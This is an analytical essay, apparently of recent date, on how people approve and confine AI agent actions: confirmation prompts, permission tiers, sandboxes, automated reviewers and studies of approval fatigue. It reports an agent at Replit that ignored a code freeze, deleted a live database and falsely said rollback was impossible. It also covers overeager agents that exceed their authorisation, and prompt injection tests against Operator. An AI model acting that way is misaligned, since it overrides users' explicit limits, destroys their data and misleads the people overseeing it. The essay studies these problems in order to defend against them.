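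Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Suppose an agent arranging a meeting for five people has invited two of them when the user shuts it down. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells anyone already invited that the meeting may not take place. They also asked whether users should approve an action only if it comes with a fallback. A fallback would also help when an approver refuses the third step of a five-step task.

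Shavit and colleagues expected competition to weaken these safeguards. If a software company believes that its rival lets agents write code without supervision, it may do the same to keep its customers, even if every company would prefer to go slower. Gwern had made a similar argument in 2016, but this guidance came from a company that was selling AI models. Shavit and colleagues presented their practices as a starting point, listed open questions for each, and warned that the practices alone were not enough.

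### Schulman's leash

In the same month, John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed a more demanding form of approval at a workshop in New Orleans. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023) starts from the possibility that AI systems will do what people intend and still leave people with little control. If these systems outperform humans at nearly every job and make decisions faster, companies will have strong reasons to let them run things, and armies and governments may too.

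Schulman proposed building capable systems that ask a person before taking any consequential action. He called this a leash, but admitted the word was slightly wrong because the model itself would enforce the limit. He did not define "consequential" precisely, but his examples were a transaction above a certain value and a decision that seriously affects someone, such as firing them.

To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay", and the AI would be responsible for making sure they understood. It might have to teach them the background first and then quiz them.

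Unlike a minimum review time, a quiz can't be passed just by waiting. But if the same AI writes the lesson and the quiz, a high mark shows only that the person understood the AI's account. Someone could answer every question correctly about a plan to dismiss an employee and never learn that the performance figures were wrong. Yudkowsky raised much the same difficulty with tool AI in 2012. It would help if the questions came from an independent source.

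Schulman thought the idea was challenging but feasible with existing methods, and that developers could start on it immediately. An assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to another website would already help protect its user from fraud. Practising on such cases would also give developers experience before the decisions became more important.

He described the proposal as preliminary and "deeply flawed in its own ways". One objection was that people would want to remove the leash because it slows things down. He worried more that regulators would face pressure to stop AI systems from doing things they should be allowed to do. He compared this with New York's subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation won a similar rule, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

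These objections conflict. If asking for approval is voluntary, competition will tend to eliminate it, but a law that prevents this could preserve approval steps that no longer serve any purpose. Limiting the rule to actions that are both serious and hard to reverse would reduce the second problem, though somebody would still have to keep the list of those actions current.

### People who connect the forums and the laboratories

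Christiano is the clearest link between the forum proposals and laboratory research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote, credited the proposal for agents that see only some of their scores to an informal essay from his series on AI control. In a later podcast interview, Daniel Filan introduced him as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team who had moved to the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy.

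The funding overlapped as well. The Future of Life Institute supported *Trial without Error* and Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had published earlier safety work by Armstrong, also supported *Trial without Error*. *Trial without Error* thanks Jan Leike, a co-author of the preferences experiments, and the paper on those experiments thanks Owain Evans, who had worked with Saunders.

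Meetings kept these groups in contact. *Alignment workshop talks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a February 2023 workshop jointly organised by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities. Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, another co-author of *Trial without Error*, both spoke. The New Orleans workshop where Schulman spoke that December had 149 participants (Tan 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, records that Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for a workshop before the same machine-learning conference.

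The evidence about Karnofsky is weaker. Amodei and colleagues thanked him for helpful discussions and wrote that systems which only make recommendations usually have limited potential for harm. That resembles his case for tool AI, but it is a common-sense observation they could easily have made without him.

Saunders's later career is harder to trace from these documents. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike credits a way of testing AI assistance to a workshop participant whose name appears in the transcript as "William Sonius". This is probably a mistranscription of William Saunders. If so, he was still working on human oversight, but the transcript doesn't show where.

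The documents on the approval systems of 2026 list contributors but not the source of the idea. Anthropic names John Hughes as the author of its article on auto mode and thanks Fabien Roger, Javier Rando and eight others. The article does not describe their backgrounds or mention the forum proposals. It presents auto mode as a safer option for users who would otherwise switch off permission prompts altogether. Some contributors may well have known Christiano's work, since the field is closely connected, but this is an inference.

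## Confirmation dialogs in the first widely used agents, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 a developer using the name Significant Gravitas released Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 language model into an agent. According to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT*, the program wrote its own prompts, so the user did not have to direct every step. But by default the user had to approve each step. Before running a command, Auto-GPT waited for the user to type "y" to authorise it, "n" to exit, or feedback for the model.

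GPT-4 could not skip this approval step, because it could only propose commands and the program around it ran them. But the user could approve commands in advance. Typing "y -10" authorised ten commands in a row, nine of which the model had not yet chosen. The user could also start the program in "continuous mode", which ran every command without asking. Auto-GPT's documentation advised against this mode and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, continuous mode moved the agent from level 5 to roughly level 10.

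Auto-GPT's developers wrote both the approval prompt and the program that ran the commands. With the Model Context Protocol (2024), a shared standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools such as databases, different companies may write the application and the tool. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation and show the user what the agent is about to send to the tool. Otherwise, a user might approve "send email" without knowing that the agent has pasted a bank statement into the message.

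The Model Context Protocol specification marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". Tool providers must check the inputs they receive and limit how often anyone can call their tools. Letting a person refuse a tool call is only a "SHOULD", and the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user, so an application that never asks for permission can still comply. The July 2026 version keeps the same recommendation.

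### How Operator sorted tasks and actions

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains that the agent looks at screenshots of its own web browser and responds with mouse clicks and typing, so it can order groceries or book a campsite on sites built for people. At first OpenAI offered it only to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan.

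OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, separates tasks from actions. A task is what the user wants, such as a new pair of shoes. Actions are the steps towards it, such as searching for shoes, going to the checkout and paying. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or anyone else, and by how easily someone could reverse the result. This led to four responses.

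| Response | Where it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Steps that commit the user to nothing | Searching, putting an item in the basket |
| Ask | Actions that change something outside the conversation | Paying, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Require the user to watch | Websites where a mistake could do more damage | Email, financial services |
| Refuse | Tasks too risky even with the user's approval | Bank transfers, buying shares, deciding on a job application |

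Operator also handed the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details.

Auto-GPT asked the user to approve every command, whereas Operator might click thirty times to buy a pair of shoes and ask only once, just before paying. Operator's approach follows the advice of Shavit and colleagues in OpenAI's 2023 guidance.

On sites that required supervision, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI called this watch mode. It could show that the user was present, but not that they were paying attention. While the user was present, Operator carried on unless they intervened, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

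### What OpenAI measured

To find out how often Operator made mistakes, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and managing email. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible, or possibly severe:

- Operator sent an email to the wrong person.
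- It wrongly removed labels from large numbers of emails, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

With 100 prompts, five such errors would be consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The list is still informative because every item is an ordinary clerical error, and the one with the most potential for harm, the medication reminder, doesn't involve money.

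OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalising actions of this kind, and tested it on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In a set of artificial examples, it refused 94% of the tasks that it should have refused outright, such as bank transfers.

The 92% figure measures the agent's behaviour but not the user's. An approval step prevents an error only if the agent asks, the question or the screen reveals the error, and the user notices it. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator reports that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and asks whether to delete them. If it had selected the wrong emails, it would ask the same question, and the user would have to spot the mistake in the screenshot.

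Recall also ignores unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be unbearable to use.

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards, mainly these confirmations, reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. It did not explain how it calculated this figure, which seems to require very attentive users. Suppose the agent would make 100 serious errors and asks for confirmation before 92 of them. If users catch all 92, the risk falls by 92%, but if they catch half, it falls by 46%. For confirmations alone to reduce the risk by 90%, users would have to catch 98% of the errors the agent asked about. Ordinary users did far worse than that with Android's permission lists, although a question about one's own shopping is easier to answer.

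The calculation also assumes that Operator is no more likely to skip asking for confirmation when it is making a mistake. I doubt this, because an agent that misreads a page could easily get the order wrong and also fail to see that the next click will place it.

AARP, the American association for older people, recounts a well-known early failure in which Operator "went rogue" in February 2025 and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*. One case doesn't show how common such failures were, but a product that asks for confirmation 92% of the time will sometimes fail to ask.

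### Why the gate is largely self-imposed

Auto-GPT's software could pause for approval before every command, whatever the command did. Operator's software could have done the same before every click, but few people would answer thirty prompts to buy a pair of shoes. Pausing only before the click that places the order requires recognising that click, and the command itself is little help. The click command listed in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) mainly gives a position on the screen, so the same command can enlarge a photograph or spend $200, depending on what the page shows there.

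OpenAI left this judgement mostly to the model. Willison's source is a copy of Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, obtained by Johann Rehberger. Under these instructions, the model was supposed to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions and messages, but not before intermediate steps such as filling a basket. Whether it asked depended on these instructions and its training. If it mistook a final step for an intermediate one, it would not ask, and on most websites the click would go through. OpenAI accordingly wrote in its launch announcement that Operator "should ask for approval", without promising that it would.

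Some of the other safeguards were enforced. Watch mode paused the agent whether or not the model detected any danger, and OpenAI blocked certain websites. A separate monitoring model could also halt Operator if the screen looked suspicious. Makers of coding agents have been able to enforce much more, because a typed command or a file path gives the software more information than a click does.

### From guardian to customer

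Yudkowsky's gatekeeper was guarding a dangerous machine, whereas Operator's user is in the position of a customer checking an order before paying.

In some ways the user is a better approver than a security expert, because the user can often tell at a glance whether the agent chose the right shoes or whether "Sam" means their brother or their boss. But users also want the order to go through, and they bought the agent to save effort. When Operator launched, Futurism complained that asking for confirmation "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user. But it also quoted a subscriber who found Operator too slow and was annoyed that it had not asked for help when it clearly needed some.

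OpenAI also considered more parties that might be "misaligned" than Yudkowsky did: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a website that tries to turn the agent against its user. Who should approve an action depends on which party is misaligned. A user who asks for something harmful would also confirm it, so Operator is supposed to refuse. In OpenAI's test, it refused 97% of harmful tasks of the kinds that only an agent can carry out. Asking the user to confirm an action makes sense when the risk is a mistake by the model.

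Hostile websites usually attack agents through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no safeguards, in 47% when its instructions included a warning, and in 23% after further work. A separate monitor caught all but one of 77 attempts by OpenAI's testers and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. When it flagged a screen, it paused the task and prompted the user to choose whether to continue.

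Confirmations also help when a website has misled an agent, because the agent may still ask before sending an email. OpenAI described them as "speed bumps" for attackers. That seems about right for confirmations the model itself initiates, since an attack on the model could also stop it from asking.

OpenAI used "misaligned" much more loosely than the forum writers would have, applying it to a model that picks the wrong item or recipient. Its list has no entry for a model that words its question to get a yes, which had been Yudkowsky's main worry about both gatekeepers and plan review. That omission was reasonable for a shopping assistant in early 2025, but it means Operator's test results have almost no bearing on the earlier debate about persuasion.

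### Did later models ask more reliably?

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and repeated the confirmation test (OpenAI, 2025). In July it merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and read connected files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) added separate results for critical actions, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several later models.

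| Model | Asked when it should have, in general | Asked before financial transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o, January 2025 | 92% | Not reported |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% |

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026, so the last two rows are comparable with each other but not with the first three. It also thought the 91% for ChatGPT agent was too low, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Even so, general recall seems to have stayed in the low nineties for eighteen months while the models became far more capable. Results are much better for payments and similar for important messages, at 98% or more in every model tested.

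This is a sensible order of priorities, but someone had to write the list of critical actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, observed that the models flag the things people care about most, and worried that they might not flag things nobody had thought to look for. The medication reminder, for example, is neither a payment nor an important message, so an agent could handle both of those categories perfectly and still set the wrong date without asking.

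Until 2026 OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it now trains the model to follow a written policy that OpenAI supplies in the system message, and a further policy from the developer building on the model. OpenAI can therefore correct a rule quickly without retraining. The model itself still decides when to ask, because it has to read the policy and apply it to the page. OpenAI also began counting unnecessary requests for confirmation, which its original recall figure had left out.

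Its guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, gives an idea of how detailed such a policy can be:

- The user has to take over for the last step of changing a password, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent must always ask at the time before it deletes data, sends a message, makes a payment, installs new software or changes who has access to something.
- Permission in the original request is enough for logging in to a site the user named, uploading files or renaming them.

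Under these rules, the agent would still ask a user who typed "clean up my old files" before deleting any. Only the user's own instructions count as permission, so a web page or email cannot grant it. The agent should do all the safe work first and ask just before the risky step, explaining what it will do and what could go wrong. With personal data, it has to ask earlier, before typing the data into a form, because some websites may collect what a visitor types before anyone presses "Submit".

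### Browser agents at the end of 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and, in *ChatGPT agent*, refers users to its successor, ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. At launch in July 2026, the browser could open only public web pages, and a task stopped if it needed a password or a payment. By November, the browser could sign in to websites and, with the user's confirmation, make payments.

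OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes two separate permissions. The first is for opening a new website. The agent asks each time by default, but the user can let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. The second is for consequential actions, which are hard to reverse or commit the user financially, legally or in some other way. The agent still asks about these actions on websites the user has allowed. Before the user enters a password, another model checks the request for signs of fraud. The user then fills in a secure form that the agent's model cannot see.

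Google's equivalent is auto browse, a Chrome feature that uses the company's Gemini model. When auto browse launched in January 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the final "buy" or "post" button themselves. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* now also describes a check at the start, in which the user reviews Gemini's plan and clicks "Start Task".

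| Stage | OpenAI's cloud browser | Google's auto browse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Begins work, asking about new websites | Shows a plan for approval |
| Choosing websites | Asks about each new site by default | Chooses sites itself, but aims to ask before opening those with highly sensitive financial or health data |
| Signing in | User fills in a secure form | User signs in, or lets Google's password manager do it |
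| Sending messages | Asks if the message is consequential | Aims to ask |
| Paying | Asks for confirmation | May ask the user to complete the payment |

The two companies ask at different times. Google's plan review can catch a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work, but the plan can't include a price or delivery date that the agent hasn't found yet. A question just before payment can include both, but by then the user has a full basket and a strong incentive to click "yes", much like the phone users who had already pressed "Download". Google asks at both points, which requires an extra click but is probably worth it for anything expensive.

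Google's confirmation step also depends largely on the model. Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" before certain actions, and lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make. It calls user monitoring the most important protection.

OpenAI has moved away from constant supervision. Operator stopped if the user left an email page, but the cloud browser can keep working on signed-in sites after the user has closed their computer, and pauses only when it needs an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a further step in Codex, the company's coding tool. If the user does not reply to a question, the model judges whether to continue on sensible assumptions or wait, and it waits when the decision is consequential.

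Neither company presents the user's approval as a guarantee. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes and any unexpected purchases. This covers even purchases Gemini makes without a confirmation prompt. Shavit and colleagues had mentioned this assignment of liability.

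## Sandboxes and permission tiers in coding agents, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent can issue hundreds of commands in an afternoon, while a shopping agent may need only one confirmation per purchase. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025. Users there could therefore either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access and approve nothing.

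The command text in a permission prompt may also reveal little about what the command will do. For example, "npm test" runs whatever test script a JavaScript project contains, and the agent may have just rewritten that script. The script can delete files, contact websites or start other programs, all with the user's permissions.

A sandbox helps with both problems. The operating system starts the command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. The limits therefore apply to whatever the test script does, and the user doesn't have to approve each command that stays within them.

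### What the agent can reach and when it must ask

Codex has two easily confused settings, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains separately. One is the sandbox mode, which determines what the agent's commands can do. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the project folder. Full access removes the limits on files and the network.

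The approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for permission. Under "untrusted", it asks before running any command outside a set that OpenAI considers safe. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

The risk of the "never" policy depends on the sandbox mode. In read-only mode, an agent that never asks for approval can only read files, and anything else it tries will fail. This suits an automated job with no user present. With full access, the same policy lets the agent do anything the user could do.

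The on-request policy relies on the agent to request escalation, which is permission to do something its sandbox does not allow. If the agent doesn't ask, the operating system still blocks the command. This is a considerable advantage over Operator, where an agent that failed to ask could place the order.

### Four actions under each setting

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to tidy up a project. The agent reads a settings file, edits a source file, installs a package (ready-made code downloaded from the internet) and deletes an old branch from the shared server. The table applies the rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* to these actions. Network access is off for the first five rows, as it is by default.

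| Sandbox mode and approval policy | Read a file | Edit a project file | Install a package | Delete a remote branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, on-request | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Read-only, never | Runs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Workspace-write, untrusted | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Workspace-write, on-request | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Workspace-write, never | Runs | Runs | Fails | Fails |
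| Full access, never | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

OpenAI recommends the settings in the fourth row for folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files so the programmer can undo a bad edit. For other folders, it recommends read-only mode.

With the recommended setting, the agent can read almost any file on the computer, including the settings file, and can edit the source file. But the project's folders for version history and Codex configuration stay read-only. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof.

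The installation needs the network, so the agent has to ask first. The user can approve it once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The agent also has to ask before deleting the remote branch, because that needs the network too.

The weakness is that the sandbox holds both actions for the same reason, although one is routine and the other may destroy a colleague's work. If the programmer gets tired of approving installations and turns on network access, the deletion may also go through without a prompt. Codex also lets the user permit particular domains, so the programmer could allow the package site but not the one that stores the shared branches. That works until the agent has a good reason to contact the second site, such as fetching a colleague's latest changes.

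Cloud versions of these tools can draw the boundary more precisely. Codex's cloud version installs packages during a setup phase. Before the agent starts work, it removes any passwords and keys the setup needed and, by default, disconnects from the internet. In Claude Code on the web, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), all exchanges with the shared server pass through a separate program that holds the real credentials. Among other things, this program checks that the agent is sending changes only to the branch configured for that session. An attempt to delete someone else's branch should therefore fail, but the agent can still publish its own work.

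### Modes and rules in Claude Code

Claude Code's permission modes mainly determine which actions need the user's approval, and its sandbox is a separate feature. This table shows how the modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* treat the same four actions when a person answers the prompts and has added no custom rules.

| Claude Code mode | Read a file | Edit a project file | Install a package | Delete a remote branch |
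|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Accept edits | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Plan | Runs | Fails until the user approves a plan | Asks | Asks |
| Don't ask | Runs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Bypass permissions | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Plan mode resembles the review that Karnofsky proposed in 2012. The agent investigates and writes a plan, which the user can revise before accepting. The user then chooses whether to review each of the agent's later edits. A user who accepts the plan and chooses not to review the edits gives the agent a good deal of freedom through one decision.

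Users can adjust these modes with rules that allow an action, require a prompt for it or deny it. The software checks the rules that deny first, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow permission therefore can't create an exception to a broad denial. If the agent joins several commands, each part needs permission.

In the tidying example, the programmer could allow the test command and require a prompt for "git push", which publishes work to the server and can also delete branches there. A user can also allow a shell command by selecting "Yes, and don't ask again" at the prompt, and Claude Code then saves the rule for future sessions in the same project. Permission to edit files without asking lasts only until the current session ends.

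Anthropic emphasises that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. They are still weaker than a sandbox because they match the wording of a command, and there are several ways to write most commands. Anthropic therefore says that a denial rule covers the form of a command the agent usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program. It recommends sandboxing for limits that don't depend on wording.

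### Fewer prompts

Anthropic added its sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025. By default, commands inside it can read most files on the computer but change only those in the project folder. They can reach the internet only through a program outside the sandbox, which asks the user about each new domain.

Anthropic was mainly concerned about prompt injection, and argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send private keys to a stranger, and an agent that could change any file might alter the system to gain network access. This is Lampson's confinement problem applied to a much less predictable program.

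In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, so a programmer who would have seen 100 prompts would see 16. Those 16 should also deserve more attention on average. At the 93% acceptance rate, the programmer would have refused 7 of the original 100. If the sandbox removed none of those 7, the programmer would now refuse 7 of 16, often enough to have a reason to read each prompt. The true share is probably lower, because people also refuse some edits inside the project.

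The 84% figure measures only the reduction in permission prompts among Anthropic's own staff, who know the product unusually well. It does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether the agent did less damage.

Anthropic went further with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The company's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a programmer can often judge a shell command, but an ordinary office worker shouldn't have to. Cowork therefore runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can run a command without restrictions if the user approves. The first version of Cowork had no such process, so a tired user couldn't approve an unrestricted command by mistake.

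Cowork also offers a setting that lets the agent read and change files in a shared folder but not delete them. For a request such as "clean up my old files", that would be safer than an approval prompt listing 1,200 file names, although the agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it.

### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own staff. Administrators set requirements that employees can't override, which permit the read-only and workspace-write modes but not full access. Codex can contact expected websites, can't contact certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

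OpenAI also has rules for particular commands. Employees' agents can view proposed code changes or inspect the logs of a running service outside the sandbox without asking, because these commands only read information. Administrators can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. A second model handles some escalation requests.

The agents' activity logs record users' instructions, approval decisions and the results of commands. If security software reports something unusual, another AI system reads these logs to help the security team decide whether the agent did what the user asked, made a harmless mistake or did something more serious. In OpenAI's 2023 guidance, Shavit and colleagues had suggested using a second AI system this way.

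OpenAI's sample configuration lets Codex write to an employee's whole development folder, not just the current project. This avoids many approval prompts for people who work on several related projects, but a mistake in one project can damage the others. OpenAI's account gives no figures for prompts or accidents, so it shows what the company considers prudent but not how well the arrangement works.

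### The deletion of a live database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

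The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The database setup explains more, because Replit applications, according to HackerNoon, used a single database for development and live customer data. An agent with permission to change test records could therefore also change real ones. The freeze relied on the agent to comply, and the software did not block the command when the agent ignored it.

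A permission prompt might have saved the data, but only if Lemkin had understood the command and realised that it applied to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a more reliable remedy, the automatic separation of development and live databases "to prevent this categorically", as The Stack reported. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the change as a beta release in which developers work on a separate database by default.

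SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, concluded that separation would have prevented the deletion. It also reported that Replit would move existing applications to the new arrangement automatically, and that Replit's checkpoints now included the database as well as the code. Checkpoints make it easier to reverse damage an agent does to something it has permission to change.

Masad also promised a mode in which users could discuss plans with the agent without risking their code. Lemkin had tried to get similar protection by announcing a freeze, but the software would enforce this mode.

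According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can access only a read-only copy of the live one. This prevents a repeat of the deletion by the same route, but the agent can still read customers' private information.

Anthropic records a case similar to Replit's, in which one of its own agents attempted to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. Anthropic attributes this to overeager action, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Such an agent may run another command because it seems useful, even after being told to stop.

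### What sandboxes cost and what they miss

A sandbox strict enough to be safe also blocks useful work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. Some programs don't work inside a sandbox, so users have to run them outside it or do without them.

Sandboxes can also be hard to build. Wiesen's team rejected three existing Windows features. One suited only programs whose needs were known in advance, but a coding agent may use almost any program on the computer. Another provided a temporary desktop separate from the programmer's real files and tools, and wasn't available on home editions of Windows.

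The team's first prototype restricted file changes well but only discouraged network use, through settings that ordinary programs could ignore. Wiesen considered this too weak. The final version runs commands under special user accounts and uses the Windows firewall to block the network for one of them. Setting it up requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

Users then have to decide where the boundary should be. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that can make a project writable while hiding the files in it that contain passwords, but someone has to know which files those are. Approving a website also allows more than it appears to. After data left Cowork through a domain that the product needed to function, Anthropic came to treat each approved domain as permission to use everything the site offers, including uploads.

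If the sandbox is too restrictive, the approval prompts return. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine escalation requests to adjust the sandbox before relying on a reviewer to approve them. It recommends narrow exceptions, such as allowing one test command rather than every Python program.

Even a well-placed boundary does not prevent harm inside it. In workspace-write mode, Codex can delete uncommitted changes to a project without asking. The version history is read-only, but that protects only work the programmer has already committed. Claude Code's accept-edits mode also permits deletions within the project folder.

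The agent's code also eventually runs outside the sandbox. If the agent writes a faulty function that deletes customer records, the sandbox will allow it like any other edit to a project file. The function may do no harm until the programmer publishes the application and the code runs with full access to the live database.

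## How carefully people review permission prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts, but users still have to answer the rest, and Claude Code users refuse very few. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that they accept 93% of prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not explain the difference, and the two figures may cover different users or different kinds of prompt, so they are not good evidence that people became less careful. Users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval.

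Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% have a rule allowing any shell command and 43% have a rule allowing any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, about half or more of the people who wrote a rule gave the agent almost free use of the shell. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off.

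People seem to become less likely to require approvals as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so some of their attention may have moved from approving commands to watching the results.

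OpenAI has seen the same habits among people using Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users who switch to full access to escape the prompts, and others who approve commands without fully understanding them. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

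### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose a programmer sees 1,000 prompts and should refuse 30. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one harmful command on average.

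Codex's automated reviewer can't get bored, but its approval rate is even higher. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and the reviewer approved 713. But it refused about 90% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, so it was not simply approving everything.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, since it shows that users don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they think it is dangerous. To find out whether users notice dangerous commands, researchers need to identify which commands are dangerous and count how often users refuse them.

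### The planted command

To test how carefully people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

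Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The AI checker in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the checker allowed. So the checker and the testers both blocked 137 commands.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
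| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the checker, they would have stopped 943. That is six more than the checker would have stopped alone, a rise from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 800 more than the person would have stopped alone.

The person adds so little partly because the testers and the checker tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of requiring two keys works best when the two keyholders make different mistakes, but here the testers were less likely to catch the commands that the checker missed.

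Testers also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue in people supervising an AI agent. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized where in a session the planted command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly reached 50 prompts more often, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

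Even when testers were fresh, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Some may not have read the prompts, and others may have read them without recognising the danger. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, which matters because fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but wouldn't help people understand what a command does.

### How far to trust the result

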